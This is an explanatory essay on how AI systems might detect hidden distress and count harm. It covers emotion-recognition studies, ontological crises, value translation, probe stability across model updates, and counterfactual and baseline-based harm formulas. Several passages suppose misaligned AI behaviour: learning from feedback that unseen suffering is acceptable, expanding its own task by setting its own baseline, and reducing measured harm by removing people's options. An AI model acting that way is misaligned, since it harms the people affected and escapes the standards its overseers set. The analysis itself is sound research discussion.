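Hearing a person's voice helps AI models detect feelings less than one might expect. In *What You Feel Is Not What They See*, El-Tawil, Sampath and Mower Provost (2026) tested models on 273 recorded monologues whose speakers had rated their own feelings immediately afterwards. Most of the models had been trained on outside observers' ratings of podcast clips. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none, an audio model's estimates of how calm or excited speakers were scored 0.48 against observers' ratings but only 0.03 against the speakers' own. For how positive or negative speakers felt, most models scored about 0.3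 against the speakers' ratings.

The results depended heavily on how much the subject mattered to the speaker, as judged by a language model. The best score for positive or negative feeling was 0.8 when the subject mattered a great deal, but scores were close to zero when it mattered little. Someone who feels low while making small talk would fall in the second group, and much subtle distress probably looks like this.

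### Why there is no independent standard

Each of these studies needed a standard for the right answer. Tieleman and colleagues used a questionnaire, Li and colleagues used the authors' own labels, and Common Sense Media used the opinions of psychiatrists. Each standard is either a person's own report or somebody else's judgment. In a suicidal crisis, later events may sometimes show who was right. But a mild low mood may leave no evidence except the person's report, and without that report there is nothing to compare the system's answer with.

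Suppose that 250 people in a group of 1,000 are mildly distressed, but only 200 of them say so on a questionnaire. A perfect detector flags all 250. A researcher who checks its alarms against the questionnaire counts 50 of them as false and concludes that 80% of the detector's alarms are correct. A second detector flags the same 200 people plus 50 who are not distressed, and it also scores 80%. The researcher cannot tell from the questionnaire that only the first detector was right about the extra 50 people. The reliability of the 83% in the earlier example also depends on how accurate its labels are.

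Training a model on questionnaires has the same problem, because the model learns to predict people's answers, including what they leave out. A model that did this perfectly would classify the 50 silent people as fine.

Tieleman and colleagues had another language model compare 750 conversations with the same users' questionnaires to look for signs of unreliable answers. The model found direct contradictions in 10% of the conversations, and in 33% of those from people with minimal scores. For example, someone might report no trouble sleeping on the questionnaire and then describe it in the chat. A minimal score can't be much higher than it should be, so many of these people had probably under-reported their symptoms. But the check can detect under-reporting only when people mention the symptoms later.

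A high score against a questionnaire can also mislead. Tieleman and colleagues note that many models for a widely used set of depression interviews got their accuracy from the interviewer's scripted questions, not from what participants said. *“Mirror” Large Language Model Evaluations of Depression are Criterion Contaminated (2025)* raises the related worry that the evidence behind a prediction can overlap with the measure used to check it, which psychologists call "criterion contamination".

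Behavioural measures would help with some of this. A phone can record when someone sleeps, moves around or replies to friends, even after they lose patience with questionnaires. This matters because people who are more depressed tend to drop out of studies early. But phones record behaviour rather than feelings, so researchers first have to ask people about their mood to learn which patterns go with low mood. The same is true of patterns in brain activity. When someone shows the pattern but says they feel fine, they may have a low mood they haven't noticed, or their mood may not be low.

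Several measures together could strengthen the case that some people have low mood they don't report. Suppose poor sleep, a flat voice and a certain pattern of brain activity usually occur together in people who report low mood, and researchers find all three in some people who don't. They could ask these people to pay close attention to their mood for a week. They would ask the same of a comparison group without the signs, because the request alone might lead some people to report feeling low. If more people in the first group then reported low mood, the measures would have picked up something that the original answers missed. The researchers would still be relying on what people say about their feelings, but only after those people had paid closer attention to them.

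## What happens to a harm concept when the model beneath it changes

A system that became able to reliably detect loneliness in people it used to classify as fine would count more harm only if its harm concept gave this loneliness a value below the baseline. When a better model divides an old category into finer ones, and a general rule gives each of them a value, the effect on the total can be calculated. When a new model replaces the old categories, somebody has to work out how the old rule applies, and researchers have proposed several ways to do this.

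### Splitting one category

Suppose a system classifies 100 people as "fine", with an average wellbeing of 60. The baseline is 50 and there is no threshold, so the system records no harm. A finer model then separates them into 50 people at 80 and 50 at 40. The average is still 60, but each person in the lower group is 10 points below the baseline, so the system now records a total shortfall of 500.

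The rule from the earlier accounting applies here: with a fixed baseline and an unchanged average, a split can never lower the total. To see why, let a category with average wellbeing m split into states with wellbeing v(s), and let q(s) be the share of people in each state. Then:

Σₛ q(s) · max(b − v(s), 0) ≥ max(b − m, 0)

The left side is the average shortfall after the split. Each shortfall is at least b − v(s), so their average is at least b − m. No shortfall is negative, so their average is also at least zero. This is a case of Jensen's inequality, which applies to any *convex* function, meaning one whose graph never rises above the straight line between any two of its points. Shortfall is convex because its graph falls in a straight line to zero at the baseline and stays there.

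Splitting the category raises the total, for each person in it, by the average shortfall after the split or the average surplus, whichever is smaller. A person's surplus is how far they are above the baseline, and it is zero for anyone below it. In the example the averages are 5 and 15, so the total rises by 5 for each of 100 people. If everyone turns out to be on the same side of the baseline, the total doesn't change. A model that divides severe misery into ten kinds might therefore help with treatment without adding to the total.

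The growth also has a limit. If 100 people have an average wellbeing of 60 on a scale from 0 to 100, their total shortfall can't exceed 2,000, however finely a model divides them. It reaches 2,000 when 40 people are at 0 and 60 are at 100.

Drawing a new distinction is different from finding out which side of an old one people fall on. Suppose the system already distinguishes "content" (80) from "lonely" (40) and gives a woman an even chance of being in either state. If she is lonely, she has a 10-point shortfall, so the system counts 5. Learning which state she is in changes that figure to either 10 or 0, which still averages 5. If the system's probabilities are accurate, learning more of this kind won't raise its total on average.

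The result can also fail if the old average was wrong. If a category valued at 45 turns out to contain people at 55 and 60, its shortfall of 5 per person disappears.

A threshold can reverse the result even when the average was right, as in the earlier example. With a threshold of 5, a shortfall of 6 for each of 100 people counts as 600, but the total falls to 400 if half of them actually have a shortfall of 4 and the other half 8. The total can also rise. A shortfall of 3 for everyone counts as 0, but if the model finds that half have no shortfall and half have a shortfall of 6, the total is 300.

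The inequality fails here because the counted harm jumps from 0 to 5 at the threshold, so the function is not convex. A designer could avoid the jump by counting only the part of each shortfall above 5. The split into 4 and 8 would then raise the total from 100 to 150. But this is the same as removing the threshold and lowering the baseline by 5 points.

### Finer categories in language models

Larger language models seem to distinguish emotions more finely. In *Emergence of Hierarchical Emotion Organization in Large Language Models*, Okawa, Zhao and colleagues (2025) gave 5,000 descriptions of situations to Llama models of three sizes. They followed each description with "The emotion in this sentence is" and recorded how likely each of 135 emotion words was to come next. They treated optimism, for example, as a kind of joy if the model tended to predict "joy" wherever it predicted "optimism",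 but less often predicted "optimism" where it predicted "joy". These relationships formed deeper and more elaborate trees of emotions in the larger models, and no meaningful tree in the much older GPT-2.

Even with finer categories, the largest model often misidentified emotions. When it read scenarios that each implied a particular emotion, it chose the right one of six broad groups 87.1% of the time, but the right one of the 135 words only 15.2% of the time. The 135-word test is hard because 37 of the words describe kinds of sadness and many are close in meaning. Confusing two words affects perceived harm most when one emotion is above the baseline and the other is below it. When Okawa and colleagues asked the model to answer as a physically disabled person, it mislabelled 26.5% of all emotions as "frustration". If a harm concept puts frustration below the baseline, this error would add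 perceived harm wherever the true emotion was pleasant.

### Replacing the whole ontology

An ontological crisis occurs when an agent's goal refers to something that its new model lacks. *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (de Blanc, 2011) gives the example of an agent that learns classical physics and aims to keep a region of space at a certain temperature, which it understands as the movement of atoms. The agent then adopts quantum physics, where atoms are not clearly defined objects, and has to translate its goal before it can plan again.

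One way to avoid the crisis is to define the goal in terms of the agent's sensor readings, because the possible readings stay the same when the model changes. De Blanc finds this unsatisfactory because the people who build an agent care about its effects on the world, and sensor readings are only a proxy for those. A harm rule like this might count complaints or questionnaire scores. It would still apply however psychology changed, but it would miss distress that nobody reports.

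De Blanc proposes translating the goal instead. He works with simple models that have a finite number of hidden states. At each step the agent acts, the world moves to a new state with some probability, and the agent observes something. For each action x, a matrix Tˣ gives the probabilities of moving between states. Another matrix, A, gives the probability of each observation in each state. The old model (subscript 0) and the new one (subscript 1) share the same actions and observations, but may have different states. The method has three steps:

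1. Construct a map φ from new states to old ones. The map is probabilistic, so it can send a new state partly to one old state and partly to another.
2. Give each new state the average value of the old states it maps to, weighted by those probabilities. If U is the old utility function, the new one is U∘φ, which gives state s the value Σᵣ φ(r | s) · U(r).
3. Choose φ so that the two models match as closely as possible in what they predict. This requires a second map, φ⁻¹, from old states to new ones, which does not have to be an exact inverse.

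To check the match, start with a new state and translate it into the old model. Let the old model predict the effect of an action, and then translate the prediction back. The result should be close to what the new model predicts directly, and the same should hold in the other direction. The models should also agree, after translation, about what the agent will observe. De Blanc measures each mismatch with the Kullback–Leibler divergence D(P ‖ Q), which is zero when Q equals P and grows as Q becomes a worse approximation of P. The best maps minimise the sum:

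Σₓ D(T₁ˣ ‖ φ⁻¹T₀ˣφ) + D(A₁ ‖ A₀φ) + Σₓ D(T₀ˣ ‖ φT₁ˣφ⁻¹) + D(A₀ ‖ A₁φ⁻¹)

De Blanc tried this on an agent that believes it is in a corridor with four places. It can move left or right, it can see only whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither, and its goal is to stand at the right end. Then it learns that the corridor has five places. De Blanc's program started from random maps and improved them in small steps. It got stuck at several different answers, but the best of ten runs mapped the new corridor's left end to the old left end and its right end to the old right end. The new right end therefore had a value of 1 and every other place a value of 0, which is what de Blanc thinks the goal should mean.

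The new middle place has no counterpart in the old corridor, and the map matched it about half to the old second place and half to the old third. Both were worth 0, so the ambiguity made no difference. If one had been worth 1, the middle place would have been worth about a half. De Blanc describes the method as ad hoc and says it would take too much computation for large models.

### A model that knows only "fine" and "distressed"

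The same method applies to a crude model of people. Suppose the old model has two states, "fine" (value 60) and "distressed" (value 20), with the baseline at 50. The new model adds "quietly lonely". Quietly lonely people go to work, say that they are fine, and respond to most of the system's actions much as contented people do. De Blanc's criterion uses only how states develop and what the agent observes in them, so the map might send "quietly lonely" 90% to "fine" and 10% to "distressed". The new state's value is then 0.9 × 60 + 0.1 × 20 = 56, which is above the baseline, so the system counts no harm even though its model now includes loneliness.

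A newly found state thus gets its value from the old states it most resembles in behaviour. Loneliness would fall below the baseline once the map assigned more than 25% of it to "distressed". That might happen if lonely people often broke down later, or if a suggestion to call a friend helped them as it helps people in obvious distress. But the less someone's distress shows in its symptoms and consequences, the more it resembles "fine" and the less harm this method finds. For the best-hidden distress, the claim about superintelligence requires another source of values.

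The result also depends on whether the designer translates wellbeing or harm. The calculation above translated wellbeing and then compared it with the baseline. A designer could instead translate the old harm scores, which are 0 for "fine" and 30 for "distressed". Loneliness would then have a harm score of 3, and any resemblance to distress would raise a state's score. The two methods differ because of convexity again, since the shortfall of an average can be smaller than the average of the shortfalls. Two designers could therefore use the same map and disagree about whether loneliness counts as harm at all.

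Designers could also abandon inheritance and teach the system a new value for loneliness. They could ask people how bad it is, and if people put it below the baseline, the harm concept would widen. Feedback on particular cases is harder, because trainers need some way to tell that the state is present. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) discusses an AI that answers questions about the weather from a report of measurements. If the trainers check its answers against a different weather station, the AI is rewarded for being right about the wind itself, and a capable one will stop relying on a wind measurement that has become unreliable. Trainers have no similar independent check for a low mood that the person hasn't noticed.

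### Whether a crisis is the right thing to worry about

Paul Christiano, who works on AI alignment (the problem of making AI systems do what people intend), doubted that future systems would have the design de Blanc assumes, in which people write down a goal in the terms of the system's own model. He thought a realistic system would have to extend its values to unfamiliar cases long before any ontological crisis. If it succeeded at this before the crisis, he thought, it would very probably continue to succeed afterwards.

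This describes language models better than de Blanc's matrices do. A language model isn't given a table of mental states and their values, but learns from examples what people call distress and has to judge new cases as they come. de Font-Reaulx, in *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values*, calls this the "value generalization problem". People care about much more than they can show through their actions, so an AI must predict the rest of their values from a limited sample. Quiet loneliness would then be one more unfamiliar case, and the system might handle it well. The weak point in Christiano's optimism is that people can confirm good generalisation only in cases they can check, so a system could have an excellent record with visible distress and still be wrong about hidden distress.

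The article *ontology identification* also predicts that the problem would arise early. In its example, an AI with the goal of making as much diamond as possible would probably find a more efficient way to represent diamonds long before it discovered any new physics, and its goal would already need adjusting then.

The article also describes what could go wrong if an AI could not change its ontology. Suppose an AI could only believe in worlds made of indivisible atoms. If it saw evidence of quantum physics, it would conclude that a giant computer made of ordinary atoms was simulating that evidence, and it would pursue diamonds in the imaginary world outside the computer. A system that could describe people only as "fine" or "distressed" might similarly treat a lonely man's behaviour as the odd habits of someone who is fine.

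### What the old value was for

Learning what a valued thing is made of can force a decision about which part mattered. *Ontology identification* gives the example of carbon-14, which forms the same chemical bonds as ordinary carbon but has two extra neutrons. An AI that valued diamonds before it knew about neutrons would have to decide whether a diamond made of carbon-14 counts. People face a harder version of this decision with chimpanzees, which have some but not all of a person's mental abilities.

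A finer model may divide distress in the same way, into bodily agitation, unpleasant feeling and a wish for the feeling to stop. Someone enjoying a horror film is agitated and may feel real fear, but doesn't want it to stop. A grieving widow may not want her grief to stop either. Once the model separates the feeling from the wish, someone has to decide which of them makes distress bad, and the number of harms the AI counts will depend on that decision.

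Eliezer Yudkowsky, another alignment researcher, suggests a default for such cases in Arbital's *Rescuing the utility function*. If something you value turns out to consist of something else, you should start by valuing the new thing as you valued the old one. He imagines a species that values warmth and then learns that heat is the disordered motion of particles. They have found out what warmth is, and a warm summer is still better than a cold winter. They would be wrong to conclude that warmth does not exist or that nothing is worth having. Similarly, learning that happiness consists of neurons firing is no reason to stop caring about it. He says that a successful rescue "adds up to moral normality".

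Under this default, perceived harm is unlikely to jump suddenly. If "fine" turns out to consist of contentment and quiet loneliness, both would keep the value that "fine" had. But Yudkowsky presents the default only as a starting point. If people had valued the heat of chilli peppers and the heat of a fire as one thing, and then learned that they were different, they might decide to keep valuing both, or they might come to feel differently about one of them.

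He also discusses values that rest on a factual mistake. Scientists once believed that heat was a fluid called caloric, and someone might have decided that this fluid was what made warmth good. After learning that caloric does not exist, they could look for the most similar fluid, but it would make more sense to go back to the warmth they liked in the first place. Designers could do something similar with "fine". If they gave it a value of 60 because they believed everyone in the category felt all right, they were wrong about the lonely people. Going back to their original concern, that people should not feel bad, would put loneliness below the baseline. Perceived harm would then rise, even though the designers' concern had not changed.

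An existing harm concept may need only local repairs. *A Causal Markov Condition for Value* (2026) shows how to break a utility function into separate terms for the variables in a causal model. When the model changes, only the terms for variables whose direct effects have changed need revising. If researchers added loneliness to a model as an effect of moving to a new city, they would have to reconsider the value of moving and assign one to loneliness, but they could keep the value they had given a broken leg.

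### Values that refer to things nobody can observe

John Wentworth describes a more basic difficulty in *The Pointers Problem*. People's values are mostly about *latent variables*, which are things they infer rather than observe directly. Someone who wants a friend to be happy wants more than to see the friend smile, since people can smile without being happy. But that person's idea of happiness is part of their own model of the world, and an AI with a different model has to work out what the idea corresponds to, which may be nothing. Wentworth asks, for example, what an AI should do for someone who values the happiness of ghosts if there are no ghosts.

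An AI that used the person's own model would make bad predictions wherever that model was wrong. If it used a better model, that model might not include the things the person values. The same could happen with psychological terms. A rule against "nervous exhaustion", in the old sense of a body running out of nerve energy, would refer to something that does not exist, although the tiredness and misery behind the diagnosis were real. Yudkowsky's advice about caloric would apply here.

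Wentworth also shows how feedback can go wrong. Suppose an AI asks people to rank several possible worlds based on pictures of each. One world contains a genocide that hardly appears in the pictures, so people rank it as highly as the others. They rank worlds lower when they see mass graves in the news. The AI may conclude that people mainly want atrocities to stay out of the news. *The pointers problem distilled*, a shorter explanation, applies the same reasoning to suffering in general. An AI that relied only on human feedback would learn that suffering is acceptable if people can't see it. This is a serious problem for any plan to learn the value of subtle distress from people's ratings of other people's lives. Most of those lives would look fine to the raters, so the system could learn to ignore the distress its better model had found.

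### When a concept is certain to translate

Later work specifies when one model's concept must also be available in another. Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, consider two agents that make the same predictions about some set of observations but explain them with different latent variables. The first agent can be sure that its concept is a function of the second agent's variables, whatever they are, only if the concept meets two conditions:

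- *Mediation*: once the value of the concept is known, the observations give no further information about one another.
- *Redundancy*: each observation is enough on its own to determine the value of the concept.

The second agent's variables must also satisfy mediation. The temperature of a gas meets both conditions. You can find the temperature of the whole gas by measuring any part of it, and once you know it, knowing how particles move in one part doesn't help you predict how they move in a distant part. The guarantee also allows for small errors, so a concept that nearly meets the conditions will nearly translate.

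Severe distress may come close to redundancy, because a person's face, sleep and messages might each be enough to identify it. Subtle distress is unlikely to, and if no single observation is enough to identify it, the theorem does not guarantee that a different model will contain the same concept, though it still might. The theorem also covers only observations on which the two models agree, and a much better model will predict some things differently.

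Finding out whether an AI has a particular concept is a separate task. *Math for AI safety* (2026) presents a theorem about agents whose utility function is known. If such an agent responds nearly optimally to every local change in its environment, its choices determine an approximate causal model of that environment, but only of the parts that affect its utility. An AI whose harm concept gave no weight to loneliness could therefore understand loneliness in detail without ever showing it in its behaviour.

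### Concepts in real models after an update

Researchers have begun to test whether a language model's concepts survive when developers update it. They mostly study harmful requests or toxic language, which are easier to label than a person's feelings. In *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, Tsatsos (2026) trained *linear probes*, simple classifiers that read a model's internal activity, to separate harmful requests from safe ones in four base models. He then applied the probes unchanged to two successors of each model, one trained on the outputs of a stronger reasoning model and the other the developer's chat version.

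The direction that separated harmful from safe requests had rotated by 17° to 35°, but the probes still worked almost as well as before. On Tsatsos's main test, the chance that a probe scores a random harmful request above a random safe one changed by between −0.011 and +0.027. A probe can still work after a fair amount of rotation because it needs only part of the old separation. Geometrically, a rotation by an angle θ leaves cos θ of the separation, which would be 82% to 86% for the models that learned from the reasoning model. The probes actually kept 88% to 98%.

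The probes also kept some of their errors. In another test, they flagged 29% to 42% of the harmless prompts that only sounded dangerous. A harm concept can therefore survive an update and still respond partly to alarming words.

Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026) were much more pessimistic in *I Can't Believe It's Not Robust*. They trained a classifier to recognise toxic comments from a model's internal representations, then disturbed those representations artificially. Even a small disturbance reduced the classifier's score from 85% to 50%, no better than chance, and the classifier was highly confident in 72% of its mistakes. But they acknowledge that real updates may not resemble their simulated ones, and Tsatsos found little damage from real updates. Their point about confidence is stronger. A broken classifier might go on producing a plausible count of harm, so developers would need to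 retest it on labelled cases after each update.

Concepts also seem fairly stable within a single model's training. *Beyond Linear Concepts* (2026) compared successive training stages of one model and found that a measure of how well its concepts aligned between stages stayed above 0.8. This suggests that the model formed most of its concepts during its initial training on text and that later training changed them only moderately.

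*Detecting and Steering LLMs' Empathy in Action* (2025) found that several separately trained models represented empathy, but a probe from one was almost useless on another, with correlations between −0.06 and 0.18. The paper compares this to word representations in different languages, which have a similar structure but need aligning before translation. *Language Models Represent and Transform Concepts with Shared Geometry* (2026) reports that concepts have consistent relations to one another across models, even when their absolute positions differ.

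How much of this structure is shared depends on how researchers measure it. The influential Platonic Representation Hypothesis holds that neural networks converge on a shared representation of reality as they grow. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) point out in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that larger networks can look more alike by chance. After they corrected for this, vision and language models still tended to agree about which items were close neighbours, but no longer about the distances between them. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, explain these conflicting results by showing that different measures test different criteria for alignment. For models trained independently, the training procedure and objective determine which criteria they reliably meet.

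If emotions follow the pattern that Gröger and colleagues found, two models could both place loneliness near sadness but at different distances. A harm concept that gives each new state the value of the nearest old state might transfer fairly well between them. One that calculates severity from distances inside the model could give different totals in each, even if both models had the same information about the same people.

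## Regret and foregone flourishing

In the examples so far, a person counted as harmed only if their wellbeing fell below a fixed baseline. With the baseline at 50, a man at 60 was unharmed, even if another career would have taken him to 80. *Foregone flourishing* is the difference between how well a life goes and how well it could have gone. People can only guess at their own, because they live only one of the lives open to them. A system with a detailed model of a person could estimate how well many of the others would have gone. Whether it would then see more harm depends on what it compares the person's actual life with.

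### Worse off than otherwise

The *counterfactual comparative account*, one of the main theories of harm, makes this kind of comparison. As *Harm, Failing to Benefit, and the Counterfactual Comparative Account* (2022) states it, an event harms someone if and only if it leaves them worse off than they would otherwise have been. This explains how a thief can harm a lottery winner by taking half the prize, even though having half a jackpot is not bad. A theory that counts only bad states, such as pain or disease, has trouble explaining that case. It also implies that there is no harm in a pleasant life that could have been much better.

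The comparative account has the opposite problem. *Harm: Omission, Preemption, Freedom* quotes a case from the philosopher Ben Bradley in which Batman buys golf clubs for Robin, but the Joker persuades Batman to keep them. Robin would have been happier with the clubs, so the account implies that Batman harmed him. Most people would say Batman only failed to benefit him, and many think harming someone is much worse than failing to benefit them. If the account were right about Robin, an AI system with a duty not to harm people would violate that duty whenever it withheld anything that would improve someone's life.

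Some philosophers try to repair the account by limiting the comparison. Thieme, in *The question‐centered account of harm and benefit*, argues that a situation raises particular questions about what is good for a person, and that only some alternatives are relevant to those questions. Computer scientists have instead made the standard of comparison an explicit input.

### Comparing with a default action

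In *Counterfactual harm*, Richens, Beard and Thompson compare what an agent did with a default action. When there are finitely many possible outcomes, their formula is:

h = Σ P(Y = y* under ā | a, x, y) · max(0, U(ā, x, y*) − U(a, x, y))

Here a is the action the agent took, x is the situation, and y is what happened. The default action is ā, and the sum runs over the outcomes y* that it might have produced. P is the probability that the default would have led to y*, given everything that happened. U measures how good a result is for the person, and the max discards cases in which the default would have been no better.

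Batman has no obligation to give Robin anything, so the natural default is that he keeps the clubs. He did keep them, so the harm is zero. If Robin had already paid for the clubs and a shop assistant refused to hand them over, the refusal would harm him because the default would be that he gets them, even though he ends up without clubs in both cases.

Richens and colleagues also describe a disease that kills half of untreated patients. Treatment 1 cures 60% of patients and does nothing for the rest, while Treatment 2 cures 80% and kills 20%. Both leave 80% of patients alive. If the default is no treatment, Treatment 1 harms nobody, because everyone who dies after it would have died anyway. Treatment 2 harms 10% of patients, since half of the people it kills would have recovered on their own. As in the earlier drug example, this difference doesn't appear in survival rates alone. A better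 model of what would have happened to each patient can therefore change how much harm a system finds, even when the default stays the same.

But by this definition, an agent that takes the default action can never cause harm. Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022), in *Quantifying Harm*, object that if the default is no treatment, a hospital that treated nobody would harm nobody. An AI system whose default was to leave people alone would also find no harm in doing nothing, even if it could foresee that its help would make many lives better. Richens and colleagues would answer that the default should depend on the case. If clinical guidelines require a treatment, the default for a doctor is to give it, so a doctor who does nothing causes harm, while a passing stranger who does nothing does not. At the other extreme, a designer could make the best available action the default, and then the system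 would do harm whenever it gave someone less than the best.

Newer work often compares the available actions with each other. *Counterfactually Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) considers pairs of actions and counts a person as harmed when the action that works better on average works worse for them. Sawant and Stensrud (2025), in *Counterfactual Harm: A Counter-argument*, warn that comparing options in pairs can produce circular rankings. In their example of three tuberculosis treatments, B is less harmful than A and C is less harmful than B, yet C is more harmful than A.

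A simple invented case shows how a circle can arise from counting the people who do worse. Suppose there are three equally common types of patient, and the numbers are how well each type does:

| | Type 1 | Type 2 | Type 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treatment A | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Treatment B | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| Treatment C | 2 | 1 | 3 |

Moving from A to B makes only one type worse off, and so does moving from B to C or from C back to A. Each treatment seems less harmful than the one before it, even though all three have the same average. A system that compared many possible lives this way might never settle on the least harmful one. Sawant and Stensrud recommend comparing expected utility instead, which always gives a consistent ranking.

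### A baseline that caps the harm

Beckers and colleagues use a baseline instead of a default action. Their formula for the harm of an action, relative to one alternative, is:

harm = max(0, min(d, u(o′)) − u(o))

The actual outcome is o, and o′ is the outcome the alternative would have led to. The utility of an outcome to the person is u, and d is the baseline. The formula measures how far the actual outcome falls below the lower of the baseline and the alternative. If there are several alternatives, the harm is the largest figure any of them gives. The harm is zero if the action didn't cause the outcome.

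They illustrate it with a restaurant bill of $100. The waiter's utility is the tip divided by 100, and the customary tip is 20%, so the baseline is 0.2. Alice can only tip in cash. If she has $5 and leaves all of it, she does no harm, because she could not have given the waiter more. If she leaves $1, the harm is 0.05 − 0.01 = 0.04. If she has $30 and leaves $1, she could have given him a utility of 0.3, but the harm is measured from the lower baseline, so it is 0.2 − 0.01 = 0.19. Any tip of $20 or more does no harm, although the waiter would prefer $30.

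The table shows the harm of a $1 tip as Alice's cash increases. The last column replaces the customary baseline with the best tip she could give.

| Alice's cash | Harm with the baseline at 0.2 | Harm with the baseline at the best possible tip |
|---|---|---|
| $1 | 0 | 0 |
| $5 | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| $10 | 0.09 | 0.09 |
| $20 | 0.19 | 0.19 |
| $30 | 0.19 | 0.29 |
| $100 | 0.19 | 0.99 |

The waiter receives one dollar in every row. As the options get better, the harm rises in both columns at first, but with the customary baseline it stops rising at 0.19.

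The formula needs both limits. Without the baseline, it would again count Batman as harming Robin. If it used only the baseline, it would count a doctor as harming a patient by performing a successful operation that could only give temporary relief, because the patient would still be less than healthy. *A Causal Analysis of Harm*, an earlier paper by Beckers and colleagues, uses this case to explain why falling below the baseline isn't enough for harm.

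In the medical example, a new option can turn an unavoidable death into a harm. Beckers and colleagues set the baseline at being cured and compare all the options at once. Even with this baseline, Treatment 1 harms nobody if the only alternative is no treatment. But 20% of patients die after Treatment 1, and Treatment 2 would have saved 80% of them, assuming the two treatments work independently. Once Treatment 2 exists, Treatment 1 therefore harms 16% of all patients, even though just as many people survive it as before.

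### When a system keeps finding better lives

An AI system that understood people in much more detail would keep discovering options like Treatment 2. Suppose a woman's wellbeing is 40, the baseline is 50, and the system at first knows of nothing that would help her, so it counts no harm in leaving her alone. If it then finds a change that would bring her to 45, leaving her alone does 5 points of harm. If it finds one that would bring her to 50, the harm is 10, and it stays at 10 even if the system finds one that would bring her to 90. With a fixed baseline, new options can increase the harm only for people below it, and never by more than their shortfall.

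If the baseline is fixed at 50, discovering better lives for the man at 60 adds no harm. If the baseline is the best life the system can foresee for him, finding lives at 70, 80 and 90 raises the harm to 10, then 20, then 30. His life and the written rule stay the same, but the baseline the rule produces rises, so the extra harm comes from redefinition. If the system considered random lives with values spread evenly from 0 to 100, the best would be worth 90 on average among 9 lives and 99 among 99, so almost everyone would have a large shortfall.

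Part of that shortfall would also come from errors in the system's estimates. Suppose the system considers 100 other lives for the man, each of which would actually be worth 60, the same as his own. Its estimates have independent, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 10. The highest of the 100 estimates will average about 85, so the system will typically report about 25 points of foregone flourishing where there are none. With 10 alternatives it would report about 15. The system could correct for this by discounting estimates that look unusually good. But it would need to know how unreliable its estimates were, and nobody can check estimates of lives that never happened.

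Another source of error is imagining an alternative that could not have happened. Richens and colleagues argue that the rival formula allows this. In their example, a soldier is drowning and an officer could swim out to him. One enemy sharpshooter will kill the soldier if the officer tries, and another will kill him if the officer doesn't. The officer stays on the bank, and the second sharpshooter fires. The definition of causation that Beckers and colleagues use lets an analyst hold some facts fixed while changing others. If the analyst holds fixed that the first sharpshooter didn't fire, a rescue attempt would have saved the soldier, so the officer counts as having harmed him by staying on the bank, even though the soldier would actually have died either way.

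Beckers and colleagues have a good reason for holding facts fixed. Suppose Batman dies of a heart attack, and a flaming cannonball hits his body a millisecond later. Without the heart attack, the cannonball would have killed him, so a simple comparison implies that the heart attack did him no harm. If we hold fixed that the cannonball didn't kill him, we get the sensible answer that the heart attack harmed him. But the method could easily go wrong when applied to whole lives. If a woman turned down a job abroad to stay with her partner, a system that held the relationship fixed might imagine her with both, when she could have had only one.

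A duty to reduce this kind of harm could also have a perverse effect, because removing the better option makes the harm smaller. If Alice loses $25 of her $30 on the way to the restaurant, the harm of her $1 tip drops from 0.19 to 0.04, and the waiter still gets a dollar. A system designed to keep this harm low could do so by preventing people from getting chances they might fail to take.

### Between harm and benefit

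With a single baseline, every life counts as either harmed or benefited. Beckers and colleagues suggest using an interval instead, with a lower limit for harm and a higher one for benefit. In their example, guests at a child's birthday party normally bring a present that costs between $15 and $20. A guest who brings a cheaper present harms the child, a guest who brings a more expensive one benefits the child, and a guest who brings one in the normal range does neither.

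For wellbeing, the interval might run from 50 to 70. If the man at 60 could reach 75, a system that left him alone would do no harm. Helping him get there would provide a benefit of 5, because only the part above 70 counts. The interval lets a designer require a system to prevent harm without requiring it to perfect everyone's life. The system could still offer the man help, but it could not justify pressing him by saying that he would otherwise be harmed. These conclusions depend on where the lower limit is.

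Beckers and colleagues give no general recipe for setting a baseline. They expect reasonable people to disagree about it, and see this as a strength because the formula shows what they disagree about. For example, a patient might die after an AI system misses an operable brain tumour. The family compares the outcome with what would probably have happened if a human radiologist had read the scan. The hospital replies that the AI is more accurate overall, so the only fair comparison is with outcomes that were possible under its policy of using the AI. The two sides might agree on every medical fact and still disagree about whether the hospital harmed the patient.

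Custom is one possible source of a baseline. It explains why leaving no tip harms a waiter in the United States but not in countries where nobody expects one. But with a customary baseline, a problem that most people have wouldn't count as harm. If mild loneliness were normal, for example, a mildly lonely person wouldn't fall below the baseline.

The person's own expectations are another source. In *Quantifying Harm*, a patient can take medication that keeps a disease stable or have an operation that will probably cure it but might be fatal. For a patient who finds anything short of full health unacceptable, the medication does more expected harm than the operation. For a patient who is used to the medication, staying on it does no harm, and the operation is the harmful choice. Judging harm this way respects what each patient cares about, but it also means fewer things count as harming people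 who have learned to expect very little.

Duties and promises seem the most suitable source of a baseline for an AI system. A shop owes its customers what they have paid for, and a doctor owes patients the standard treatment. Developers, lawmakers and users could similarly decide what a system owes the people it deals with. They might also ask what those people would approve of if they were well informed. Either way, the baseline would come from a decision that people could examine and dispute. A system that used the best life it could foresee as the baseline would set its own standard and expand its own task with each discovery.

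### What people regret

Regret seems to offer a more modest way to find foregone flourishing, because people compare their own lives with the alternatives. *Past and future regret and missed opportunities* defines regret as an emotion people feel when they think about how a different decision would have left them better off. *At Least I Tried* says that regret grows with the gap a person perceives between what happened and what could have happened. Regret therefore resembles a harm formula whose baseline is the life the person imagines.

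*The Temporal Pattern to the Experience of Regret* (Gilovich and Medvec, 1994) is the best-known research on missed chances. When Gilovich and Medvec telephoned 60 adults, 75% regretted things they hadn't done more than things they had done. They then asked 77 people, from students to nursing home residents, to describe their biggest regrets. Failures to act made up 63% of the regrets about things within people's control. Missed education and failing to seize the moment were the most common. Eleven answers mentioned an interest the person had never pursued, and none mentioned time wasted on one.

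Gilovich and Medvec proposed that people regret their actions more at first, but regret their failures to act more in the long run. In one study, they asked 32 adults to compare their biggest regret of each kind. When considering the past week, 47% regretted the failure to act more than the action, compared with 84% when considering their whole lives.

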